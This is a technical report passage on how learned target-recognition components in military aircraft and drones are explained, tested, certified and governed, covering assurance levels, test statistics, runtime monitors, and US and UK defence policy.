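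Making the system's errors more regular may work better than explaining them. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises a study of 25 people in which Bansal and colleagues identified three ways to help users form an accurate mental model of a system. Developers can remove irrelevant features, make errors less random, and simplify the boundary between the system's answers.

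### Accepting wrong answers

Research on military decision aids distinguishes two kinds of mistake. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* defines misuse as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice. A useful explanation should reduce at least one of these without increasing the other by as much.

In a later study by Bansal and colleagues, with over 1,500 participants, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's decisions, even wrong ones. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar effect with explanations written by language models. People relied on the AI more when it gave explanations, and much of the increase came from trials where the AI was wrong. Their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

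Reliance can rise without changing accuracy because the two kinds of mistake offset each other. Suppose an AI gives 100 yes-or-no answers, of which 70 are right, and a user who rejects an answer chooses the opposite:

| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | User's correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 60 + 20 = 80 |
| With explanation | 64 | 14 | 64 + 16 = 80 |

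The user accepts eight more answers and is still right 80 times, but misuse has risen from 10 cases to 14. If the AI has labelled a bus as a tank, accepting that label may be far worse than missing a real tank.

These findings conflict with Turek's conclusion that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. The type of explanation may account for some of the difference. A heat map centred on empty ground can expose a mistake, but a fluent paragraph written to persuade can make the same mistake sound reasonable.

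Research on automation in general is more encouraging. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation and moderately improved their speed. It also made them depend more on the automation. However, transparency in that analysis included showing people the raw data behind the advice, which lets them check the advice. Few operators could check a learned feature this way.

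Some of the systems also displayed their confidence. *A Comprehensive Perspective* also summarises a study of 72 people by Zhang and colleagues, in which users' trust rose and fell with the AI's confidence scores. This helps only if the scores are accurate. Scores from a program as overconfident as the US Air Force's experimental one would have encouraged misuse.

### Evidence from military tasks

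There is little direct evidence on military users. In *AI Explainability and Acceptance*, plausible heat maps did not improve mine classification. *From transparency to trust*, which covers a doctoral project on object detection for defence, describes the practical contribution of explanations as still limited. Other experiments test how people respond to military AI without explanations, which at least shows how much misuse and disuse an explanation would have to correct.

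*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most trials, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change their original answer.

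On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Counting only trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% right in practice, while the civilians got 52%, barely above chance. The adjustment may not fully remove that advantage.

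Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make disuse far more common than misuse. This figure is probably too high, because it counts a trial as a rejection whenever the participant did not switch answers. The 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519), so many of the "rejections" were probably cases where the cadet had already given the right answer.

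Fatigue can also change how useful an aid is. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested software that points out possible undersea threats. The software did not improve performance when people were alert, but those using it did not get worse at detecting threats as they tired. Tired participants also became more confident in their false alarms. An experiment that tested explanations only on rested volunteers could miss such effects.

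The West Point cadets responded to information about testing even though nobody explained the individual recommendations. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively trained and tested as when they read that its testing was unfinished. The experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random, whichever description the cadets saw, so the description was no guide to whether the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless take the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust.

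## How a learned component is certified

An airworthiness authority decides how much testing aircraft software needs and what else its developer must show. The authority's methods depend on people writing down what the software should do and then writing code that does it. Nobody writes a trained network's weights, so the methods do not fit trained networks.

### How authorities check ordinary software

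Military aircraft fall outside European civil aviation law, and each state certifies its own. *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023) reports that military programmes increasingly adopt civil standards anyway. The A400M transport aircraft, for example, has to meet DO-178C, the main civil standard for airborne software.

Certification starts with a safety assessment of what would happen to the aircraft if the software malfunctioned. This assessment sets the assurance level, and a higher level requires more documents, reviews and tests.

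| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code that the tests must run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | Every branch, and each condition must be shown to matter on its own |
| B | Hazardous | Every branch |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set amount |
| E | None | DO-178C gives no further guidance |

Authorities examine how developers write software because the failure rates that matter most are too low to measure. Capdevila Llompart puts the limit for the worst failures at 1 in 100 million for military designs and 1 in a billion for civil ones. Demonstrating the military figure per flight hour would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years of nonstop flying by one aircraft.

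Suppose a requirement is that the software show a warning when fuel pressure exceeds 50 units. A programmer writes one line that compares the pressure with 50 and another that turns on the warning. A reviewer can trace both lines to the requirement, and a tester can try 49, 50 and 51. Structural coverage analysis then shows which lines the tests ran. If no test ran a line, either the tests missed the requirement behind it or no requirement calls for it.

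*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains why these checks fail for a neural network. The intended behaviour comes from training data, not from a list of "shall" statements. People cannot interpret the weights and so cannot trace them to requirements. A reviewer who finds a weight of −0.08 in an edge filter cannot tell which requirement it implements, or whether −0.07 would be a mistake.

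Structural coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network, because the code that runs the network is mostly a short loop that multiplies, adds and sets negative sums to 0. Processing a single image that produces both positive and negative sums executes every line of that loop. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that one test case can give 100% coverage.

Testers could count how many neurons have been active at least once, but a neuron that responds to both turrets and grass would count as covered after a picture of grass, even if no test image contained a turret. Combinations of active neurons matter too, and 1,000 neurons that can each be on or off have too many combinations to test.

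The loop itself is still ordinary code, and authorities can check it in the ordinary way. The missing evidence concerns the weights.

### The W-shaped process

Learning assurance is meant to supply that evidence. Conventional development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through tests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean added a second V for learning, which makes a W. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are turning the idea into a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. The main steps are:

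1. Engineers assign a function to a "machine learning constituent", which is the model together with the processing of its inputs and outputs. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) explains that these parts are too closely linked to test separately.
2. They turn the system's requirements into more detailed ones and describe the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the constituent has to work.
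3. They write requirements for the data, collect images that meet them, and divide the images into training, validation and test sets.
4. They choose a network design, train it, and document its structure and settings.
5. They check that the requirements are correct and consistent with one another. The draft standard calls this validation, although it has little to do with the validation images.
6. They verify the data and the trained model against the requirements.
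7. In the second V, they adapt the model to the aircraft's computer, build it with ordinary software and hardware methods, and test it again there.

The last step matters because an aircraft's computer may be too small for the original network, so engineers may delete some weights and round others. Suppose a network scores an image 5.02 for "T-72" and 4.99 for "T-62". If rounding lowers the first score by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02, the answer changes to "T-62" even though the code is correct. Engineers can detect this only by testing the complete constituent.

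The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries that the draft standard concentrates on the development process instead of the finished network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants evidence about the deployed model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes, and its behaviour outside the ODD. The concern is fair, because a team could follow every step, keep perfect records and still produce a network that relies on grass. But evidence about the finished model comes from test data, so its quality depends on how well those data were chosen.

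### From a requirement to a test

De Cacqueray and colleagues work through the first V for two hypothetical Airbus systems. One is the infrared target recogniser for a drone. The other helps a tanker aircraft refuel fighters in flight by finding an F-15 or F-16 in camera images and drawing a box around it. Their safety assessment gives this detector level D, because its failures should have no more than minor effects. One of its requirements develops like this:

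| Stage | Content |
| --- | --- |
| System requirement | Work in clear and cloudy skies |
| ODD condition | Work on cloudy mornings, sunny mornings, cloudy afternoons and sunny afternoons |
| Data requirement | Each of the four conditions makes up 25% of the images in the training set and the main test sets |
| Labelling rule | Sort the images into the four conditions by their average brightness |
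| Test | Reach a minimum average precision on images the network has not seen, then run simulated scenarios from across the ODD |

This lets a certifier trace the sky requirement to a folder of images and a test score, though not to a specific weight in the model.

The chain can still break. Average brightness cannot reliably separate mornings from afternoons, and a sunny scene over dark sea may be dimmer than a cloudy one over pale desert. The shares can also be right while the combinations are wrong. Another data requirement fixes how many images show each aircraft, and this dataset would satisfy both:

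| Aircraft in the image | Sunny | Cloudy | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F-15 only | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| F-16 only | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| All images | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If each half of the dataset is divided equally between morning and afternoon, every lighting condition makes up the required 25% and the dataset passes its checks. But a model could still use the weather to identify the type of any aircraft that appears alone, as in the old story of the tanks and the clouds. The main test sets follow the same percentages, so they might not reveal the problem. De Cacqueray and colleagues give only sample requirements, and a real project could add one for each combination of aircraft and weather.

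De Cacqueray and colleagues include explainability in the verification step to identify possible biases. A heat map that highlighted the sky would be a useful warning, but sunlight also changes the aircraft's own pixels, so the map might highlight the aircraft and look reassuring even if the model is biased. Counting the combinations in the dataset is a more reliable way to check for a suspected bias, so explanations are more useful for finding biases that nobody has suspected.

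The target recogniser's requirements have a different kind of gap. The system must work in desert, mountains, cities, coasts and forests, but the more detailed version leaves out desert. It lists snow, forest, sea, mountains or rocks, and urban areas, and the datasets must contain 20% of each. "Rocks" may be intended to include desert, and the example is only an illustration, but a recogniser could meet every data requirement without being trained on any images of sand. The validation step is meant to catch such omissions, and a reviewer could catch this one without understanding neural networks.

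### What level E implies

The recogniser gets the lowest level, E. Its output goes to a human operator who makes the decision, so the safety assessment finds that its errors have no safety effect. The refuelling detector, which might delay a transfer of fuel, therefore faces stricter safety requirements than the recogniser, which might label a bus as a missile launcher.

This is because an airworthiness assessment determines whether the aircraft is safe to fly, and a wrong label does not make a drone crash. The European Defence Agency separates safety-critical functions from mission-critical ones, whose failure could prevent a mission from succeeding. The error with the bus fits neither category well, since it poses no danger to the drone and a crew that destroys the bus may report a successful mission.

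The US military standard MIL-STD-882E, which the agency quotes, defines safety more broadly, as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage to property, and does not restrict this to people on board. Under that definition, an assessor could reasonably treat a misidentified bus as a hazard.

Level E also depends on the operator catching the recogniser's mistakes, and the assessment in effect assumes that operators catch all of them. Suppose the recogniser wrongly labels 1 in 100 civilian vehicles as targets. If operators reject 80% of those labels, 1 in 500 civilian vehicles is still treated as a target; if they reject only 20%, 1 in 125 is. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and experiments on misuse of automated advice support the warning. Developers could measure the rejection rate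 with real operators under time pressure before they claim level E.

Even at level E, the customer has to qualify the performance of the recogniser in the Airbus example, and a weapon still needs a legal review. De Cacqueray and colleagues also recommend learning assurance at level E, because mission success depends on the recogniser. This is good advice, but a customer who wants learning assurance has to put it in the contract.

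The contract also has to specify the right metric. The example requires a minimum average precision across all target classes, but an average can hide a serious weakness in one class. If seven of eight classes scored 100 and the eighth scored 20, the average would still be 90.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a customer wants an error rate below 1 in 1,000. If p is the true error rate and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is

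(1 − p)ⁿ

A recogniser with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse has less than a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a mistake. Completing them all without a mistake therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate, which is also how the figure of 300 million flight hours was calculated. A single error raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials.

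A perfect score on the standard MSTAR test may not be enough to certify a network, even though the test has 3,203 images, because the images are not independent. Many show the same vehicle from neighbouring angles on the same ground, so a network that gets one right will probably get the next one right too. This is even clearer with video, since a drone circling one tank and filming at 30 frames per second collects 2,995 images in about 100 seconds.

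A standard correction estimates how many independent trials a set of similar images is worth:

effective trials = n / [1 + (m − 1) r]

Here m is the number of images in each group of near-duplicates, and r is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For 3,000 images in 100 groups of 30:

| Correlation r | Effective trials | Error rate that a perfect score rules out |
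| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% or more |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% or more |
| 1 | 100 | 3% or more |

Near-duplicates do even more damage when some are in the training set and others are in the test set. One Airbus data requirement is that each image be allocated to only one dataset. Two consecutive frames of the same tank are different images, so a developer could train on one, test on the other and still comply. Keeping all images from the same flight, site or individual vehicle in the same dataset would prevent this.

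Even with independent images, the result applies only to conditions like those tested. Suppose a network's error rate is 0.1% in tested conditions, but 10% of the images on a real mission show new kinds of scene, and it gets about 77% of those wrong, as Shaya's network did. Its overall error rate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 77%, or about 7.8%, which is 78 times the rate in tested conditions.

Testing every condition separately takes many images. The recogniser's ODD has 15 combinations of three times of day and five environments. Supporting a claim that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 in each combination would take about 45,000 independent images in total, and more if the eight types of target were also tested separately. EASA also wants applicants to give quantified bounds on how well a model generalises, and it has funded research on practical ways to do so. These bounds cannot cover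 conditions that the developers left out of the ODD.

### What a formal proof can show

A formal proof covers every input in a defined set instead of a sample. For image networks, the usual property is local robustness. A network is robust at image x if it gives the same answer for every image x′ that satisfies

|x′(i) − x(i)| ≤ ε for every pixel i

where ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel.

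Suppose the edge filter with rows (−1, 0, 1) reports an edge whenever its weighted sum is above 20. On the patch with rows (1, 1, 9), the sum is 24. If every pixel can change by up to 0.5, the six non-zero weights can change the sum by at most 6 × 0.5 = 3, so it stays between 21 and 27. This proves that the filter reports an edge for all of the infinitely many patches within that range of changes, which testing could not do. If every pixel can change by up to 1 (ε = 1), the sum could fall to 18, so the filter is not robust to changes of that size on this patch.

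Deeper networks are harder to certify. Suppose a later neuron subtracts one copy of this filter's response from another. The result is always 0, but a simple method that tracks only the range of each response, here 21 to 27, gives a range of −6 to 6. Such errors grow from layer to layer until the method cannot prove anything, even about a robust network. More precise methods track how the responses are related, but they take much more computing time.

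A successful robustness proof covers only small changes to each pixel. Turning a tank by a few degrees changes many pixels by far more than a typical ε, so the proof does not cover the turned tank. The proof also does not show that the network classifies images correctly or uses the right features. A network that answers "tank" for every image is perfectly robust, and one that identifies vehicles by the grass can be robust to small changes.

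Proving that a network recognises tanks would require a mathematical definition of all the images that show a tank. No such definition exists, and if it did, there would be little need to train a network on examples. Engineers could use a simulator to define the radar image of a T-72 from every angle, then try to prove that the network labels all of those images correctly. This would give them a specification, but the proof would cover only simulated tanks, so its value would depend on how closely the simulator matched a real radar.

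Some networks have a natural specification. The FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed on how to show compliance for a small level D network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Engineers can presumably run that algorithm to find the right answer for any flight, but they could never do the same for a blurred vehicle in an infrared image.

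Ordinary code is also much easier to specify. "This program never reads memory outside its own array" is a precise statement that a computer can check. Proofs of such properties used to take experts years of work, but language models now help to write them. The same approach could make the code around a recogniser much more trustworthy, for example by proving that the loop that multiplies and adds uses the weights correctly, whatever the weights encode.

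### Secrecy, scarce data and an adaptive enemy

An accurate ODD is harder to write for military projects. De Cacqueray and colleagues point out that a customer may keep operational details secret from the developer, who then trains and tests the network for the wrong conditions. The datasets and tests may match the ODD perfectly even though the ODD is wrong. They propose involving the customer in training.

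Secrecy limits the supply of real images, so developers turn to synthetic ones. The European Defence Agency accepts this but wants measurable evidence that synthetic data represent real conditions. Without that evidence, a high test score can be misleading, because the simulator's mistakes may appear in both the training and test images and so not lower the score.

An enemy also chooses some of the inputs. The Airbus example requires the recogniser to resist decoys, which appear in 10% of the images in the training and main test sets and 40% of those in the robustness set. This tests the decoys the developer knows about. The statistics of a clean test assume that missions present the same mix of images as the test. An enemy will repeat whatever trick works, so a weakness that appears in 1 test image in 10,000 could appear in every image of a battle.

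The European Defence Agency's white paper is inconsistent about how urgent the threat of deception is. One passage calls tricks such as painting tanks pink a remote concern while AI still lacks more basic abilities, such as driving across country without satellite navigation. Another describes an enemy who covers missile batteries with vegetation overnight, so that a network on a fighter aircraft stops detecting them. The second passage is more convincing for target recognition, because camouflage is an old and cheap military practice.

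In the white paper's example, engineers have to retrain the network before the next day's mission. Repeating the full approval process could take too long, and the agency admits that developers and authorities still need to invent a faster one. They would have to balance the safety of the system and its users against the value of the mission.

A retrained network is hard to certify because its weights have changed, so the old network's clean test result no longer applies. Engineers can rerun the old tests automatically, which at least shows whether retraining has damaged existing abilities. But they may have only 30 images of the new camouflage, and 30 correct answers out of 30 support only the claim that the error rate is below about 10%.

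### Checks during operation

The European Defence Agency concludes that AI shifts the balance from development assurance, which happens before a system enters service, towards runtime assurance. Monitors compare the system's inputs and outputs with stated limits as it operates. When something is wrong, they trigger a response, such as an alert, a switch to a backup or a reduced set of functions.

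Some limits are easy to monitor, such as Shaya's proposed limit on a radar's viewing angle. Ordinary code can enforce this limit, and authorities can certify that code by the usual methods because it has a clear requirement. Other monitors might check whether a vehicle's label keeps changing from frame to frame, or whether its measured length is possible for the type the network assigned.

Suppose 100 images in 1,000 come from unfamiliar scenes, where the network is wrong 77% of the time. A monitor detects 90% of them and also rejects 5% of the other 900 by mistake:

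| | No monitor | With monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images sent to an analyst | 0 | 90 + 45 = 135 |
| Unfamiliar images that the network labels | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong labels on unfamiliar images | 77 | about 8 |

This is a large improvement, but an analyst has to examine 135 images. The system also needs a safe fallback for when the monitor flags a problem. For the refuelling detector, the human operator can take over the boom. A reconnaissance drone can report "unknown", but a weapon in its final seconds of flight may have no good alternative.

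A monitor that detects unfamiliar ground or new decoys would probably have to learn from data too, and would then need the same kind of evidence as the recogniser. An enemy could also try to deceive both at once.

The agency argues mostly that runtime monitoring is needed. It shows that development assurance is becoming harder, but offers no measurements of how well monitors compensate, and it lists several parts of runtime assurance as research topics. Monitoring seems clearly worthwhile for conditions that simple instruments can check. There is much less reason to give a developer credit for a learned monitor that nobody has tested in new conditions.

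### Standards and rules in late 2026

ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for AI in aircraft and ground equipment, remains unfinished. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind. The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). A presentation that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), set a publication target of June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists expected dates of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for the supporting information and worked use cases.

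Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. It also assumes that engineers train the network with labelled data before it enters service and that the network does not learn afterwards. The standard would suit the refuelling detector. The target recogniser, at level E, is below this range, so its developer would be following the standard by choice.

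EASA's rules are also still proposals. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and which EASA presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the specifications to each area of aviation.

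In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its third and last planned concept paper on AI, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends EASA's guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present. None of this binds military aircraft, although defence authorities often adapt civil rules.

The FAA has started with individual projects instead of a general standard and agrees with each applicant on the evidence it will accept. This produces approvals sooner, but a supplier may have to prepare different evidence for Europe and the United States.

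The Pentagon has its own guidance for testing AI-enabled systems. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the documents in force in November 2025 by following an imaginary targeting system through the planning stage of a software purchase. They rated the guidance on each topic as explicit, partial or absent:

| Topic | Rating |
| --- | --- |
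| Testing and evaluation | Explicit |
| Data governance and rights | Partial |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial |
| Monitoring and updates in service | Partial |
| Human oversight | Partial |

Testing received the top rating only because of supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. That guidance explains how to judge a system whose results vary and how to map its performance across operating conditions. The basic test instruction, from 2020, is much less specific about AI. One person assigned the ratings, so they are more an informed judgement than a measurement.

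For target recognition, the most serious weakness is in monitoring and updates. Lugo and Davis found that the guidance only partly specifies how to detect declining performance and what should trigger retraining. A programme office could therefore have a sound plan for testing the first version of a targeting network but no clear rule for deciding when new camouflage has made the test results outdated.

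## What defence rules say about explanation

The American and British defence ministries both have rules on explaining AI, but neither requires anyone to be able to explain why a network labelled a particular truck a tank. The American rule applies to weapons and concerns the technology and data behind them. The British rule applies to most military AI and concerns how much each group of people needs to understand. NATO has a broad principle on explanation, and the treaty article on reviewing new weapons does not mention it.

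### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to choose appropriate technologies and data sources that staff can inspect and audit and that are "explainable by relevant personnel".

The wording is "explainable by" rather than "explainable to", so somebody must be able to give an explanation, but nobody in particular has a right to receive one. The clause covers technologies and data sources, not individual outputs. An engineer who can describe the network's design, training and image sources would probably satisfy it, even without knowing whether the network identifies a tank by its gun or by the grass beneath it.

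A stricter reading is possible, since the trained weights are part of the technology and explaining it could include explaining what they do. But the directive also repeats the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, and the "traceable" principle favours the looser reading. It requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, including through auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. A developer can supply all of these without examining the network's internals.

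The appropriate amount of explanation depends on the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, or of outsiders interfering with the system. A recogniser that selects targets for a missile should therefore need more explanation than one that aims a radio jammer. However, the directive has no levels like the A to E scale for aircraft software. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for writing "concrete, testable requirements" for the ethical principles. A programme office that has only the directive can't tell whether its explanation is good enough.

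The Department of Defense also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example by clearly showing which actions the system will perform and which are left to them. The interface must give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A display that reads "automatic tracking on" helps to meet these requirements, but it doesn't explain why the system classified an object as a tank.

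### Which systems the American clause covers

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but not unarmed platforms. A recogniser on an unarmed reconnaissance drone therefore falls outside it, even if a crew elsewhere bombs the vehicles the recogniser labels. The ethical principles still apply to that recogniser, since they cover the department's AI in general, but they do not contain the word "explainable".

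The clause on explanation applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but the level of scrutiny differs. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. With some exceptions, mostly for defending bases, ships and vehicles, it needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, and it needs neither approval.

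The same network could fall into either category. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. If the drones no longer needed the operator's approval, the recogniser's weights and mistakes would stay the same, but the weapon would probably need the senior review.

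The boundary is also unclear in some cases. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the formation breaks up before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected. In practice the recogniser would decide which vehicles belonged to that group, which is much harder than recognising a tank because two T-72s from different units may look the same on radar.

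An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the original approval. If engineers retrain a recogniser on images of new camouflage, all its weights may change slightly, and nobody can tell from the weights alone whether the change is substantial enough to require a new review. The engineers could compare test results from before and after retraining. They could also use techniques that identify learned features to check whether the network still relies on the same ones.

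### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), directing the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), NSPM-11 gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July.

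The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum calls for fielded systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and for clear lines of accountability. Testers can measure the three quoted qualities from outside, by changing the inputs or giving the system orders and recording what it does. A recogniser could pass these tests even if no one could explain how it works. Accountability is harder to separate from explanation, because investigators may need an explanation to assign blame.

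Explanation does not seem to have been central to the argument over the rewrite. In a letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that the 90-day deadline might leave too little time to analyse the risks to American troops. As DefenseScoop quotes him, he credited the 2023 directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area, can be stopped and resist manipulation. The list omits explanation. Just Security's main proposals are about definitions. The evidence is only a letter and an article, but it suggests that the Pentagon could weaken the clause without attracting much attention.

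Congress could put some of these duties into law, and the Pentagon could not then remove them by itself. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law and require systems to give controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of "target selection data and logic". The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang judged it uncertain whether the Senate's language would reach final passage.

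The word "logic" fits ordinary software better than a learned recogniser. A program that fires only when an object is longer than six metres and moving can record that both conditions were true, whereas a network can record only its millions of weighted sums.

Even so, the requirement could be valuable if it led developers to store the original image and the exact version of the network. An investigator could then repeat the decision, and replace the grass or remove the gun to see whether the label changed. This would not take much storage. A radar image 128 pixels square takes up about 16 kilobytes at one byte per pixel, so the images for a thousand decisions take up about 16 megabytes. A network with 58 million weights takes up about 232 megabytes at four bytes per weight, and the developer has to store each version only once. The harder problem is that a munition destroys its own records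 when it explodes. It would have to transmit the image first, and an enemy may be jamming the link.

The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could reveal patterns that can't be seen in any single record, such as repeated errors on one kind of terrain. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that systems work as expected against adaptive enemies. Liang notes that the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

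### Britain's JSP 936

British policy is broader than the American directive and states more openly what explanation can achieve. Joint Service Publication 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), explicitly covers software that detects and recognises objects for intelligence and surveillance. It therefore applies to a recogniser on an unarmed drone, which the American directive leaves out.

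The policy uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that staff ought to apply as far as possible. Its principle of understanding is a "must". Relevant people have to understand both AI systems and their outputs "appropriately", and designers have to build in ways to make that possible. The mention of outputs goes further than the American clause. The detailed paragraphs are less demanding:

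| Paragraph | Content | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | Single decisions may be impossible to explain, so testing is critically important | Statement of the ministry's view |
| 61 | Identify each group that deals with the AI and work out how much it needs to understand | Must |
| 62 | Fit explanations to each group's needs | Should |
| 63 | Set up ways for each group to reach an appropriate level of understanding | Should |
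| 64 | Take security, privacy and intellectual property into account when giving people information | Must |
| 64 | Find another way to achieve sufficient understanding when full visibility is not possible | Should |

So a project team has to find out what each group needs to understand, but providing it is only recommended. Similarly, paragraph 64 requires considering the reasons for secrecy but not making up for it. A team that gave operators no explanation would still violate the general principle, but the word "appropriately" leaves a lot of room to argue about how much explanation is enough.

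Paragraph 60 is the most important for learned features. In it, the UK Ministry of Defence accepts that designers and operators may know well how a network was trained and still be unable to explain one of its decisions in human terms. The ministry says, "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." It holds that people can still understand a system's overall risk and use that understanding to judge whether the benefits justify the risk. This is close to Nathan Wood's argument that a commander needs to know when a system will work, not how.

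That position relies heavily on testing, which the policy supports with several compulsory requirements. Teams must define the operating context and communicate it to operators and to the people who own the risk. They must set performance targets and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. They must also define and demonstrate how the system responds to reasonably expected inputs outside its intended design. For a radar recogniser, this could mean showing it vehicles on new terrain and checking that it reports "unknown".

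Under the section on bias, teams must analyse their data, learning algorithms and models for unwanted bias that may cause unintentional harm. This requirement might do more to uncover shortcuts than anything in the section on understanding. The ministry seems to have been thinking mainly of discrimination against groups of people, but it also mentions skewed datasets. A dataset in which every tank stands on dark grass is skewed, and a network trained on it might label a bus on dark grass as a tank. If the requirement covers such cases, a developer would have to check whether the network relies on the background, even though nobody has to explain an individual label.

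Opacity can also be a reason not to use AI. If a component carries major risk or worse, the team should record why it chose AI over existing technology, given AI's potential for "unpredictable and opaque behaviour", and get agreement at the appropriate level.

### How firmly the British policy binds

The policy applies to the ministry's staff, who work with suppliers to meet its requirements. If an AI application cannot comply with a requirement, the team can tailor the policy, as long as they assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note describes the document as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

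A project's level of ethical risk determines who approves it. Critical and severe risks go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary (a senior civil servant) or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to defence-level bodies, and moderate and minor risks stay within the organisation that runs the project. AI used in "kinetic effects", which include firing weapons, merits special attention.

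The rating covers residual risk, the risk that remains if all safeguards work as intended. Suppose a recogniser's mistakes would be a major risk if the system acted alone, but the team counts an operator's check as a safeguard and lowers the rating to moderate. The project then no longer needs defence-level approval, even if operators under time pressure accept most of the wrong labels. The Airbus recogniser's level E depended on the same assumption about operators.

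The UK Ministry of Defence left much of the practical detail for Part 2 of the policy, which it planned to develop during 2024. This detail includes the framework for assessing ethical risk, on which the approval levels depend. By November 2024 the ministry had issued preliminary guidance internally, including sets of assurance questions and a template for a model card, a short document that describes a model. The ministry also committed to reviewing the policy at least every two years, so the first review was due by November 2026.

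Each major organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must submit an annual statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. When an AI system moves from development to operational use, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. This makes it harder for a developer to hand over a network with only an impressive test score. But the officer doesn't have to understand the network's learned features, so a thorough set of test results could be enough.

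### NATO and the European Union

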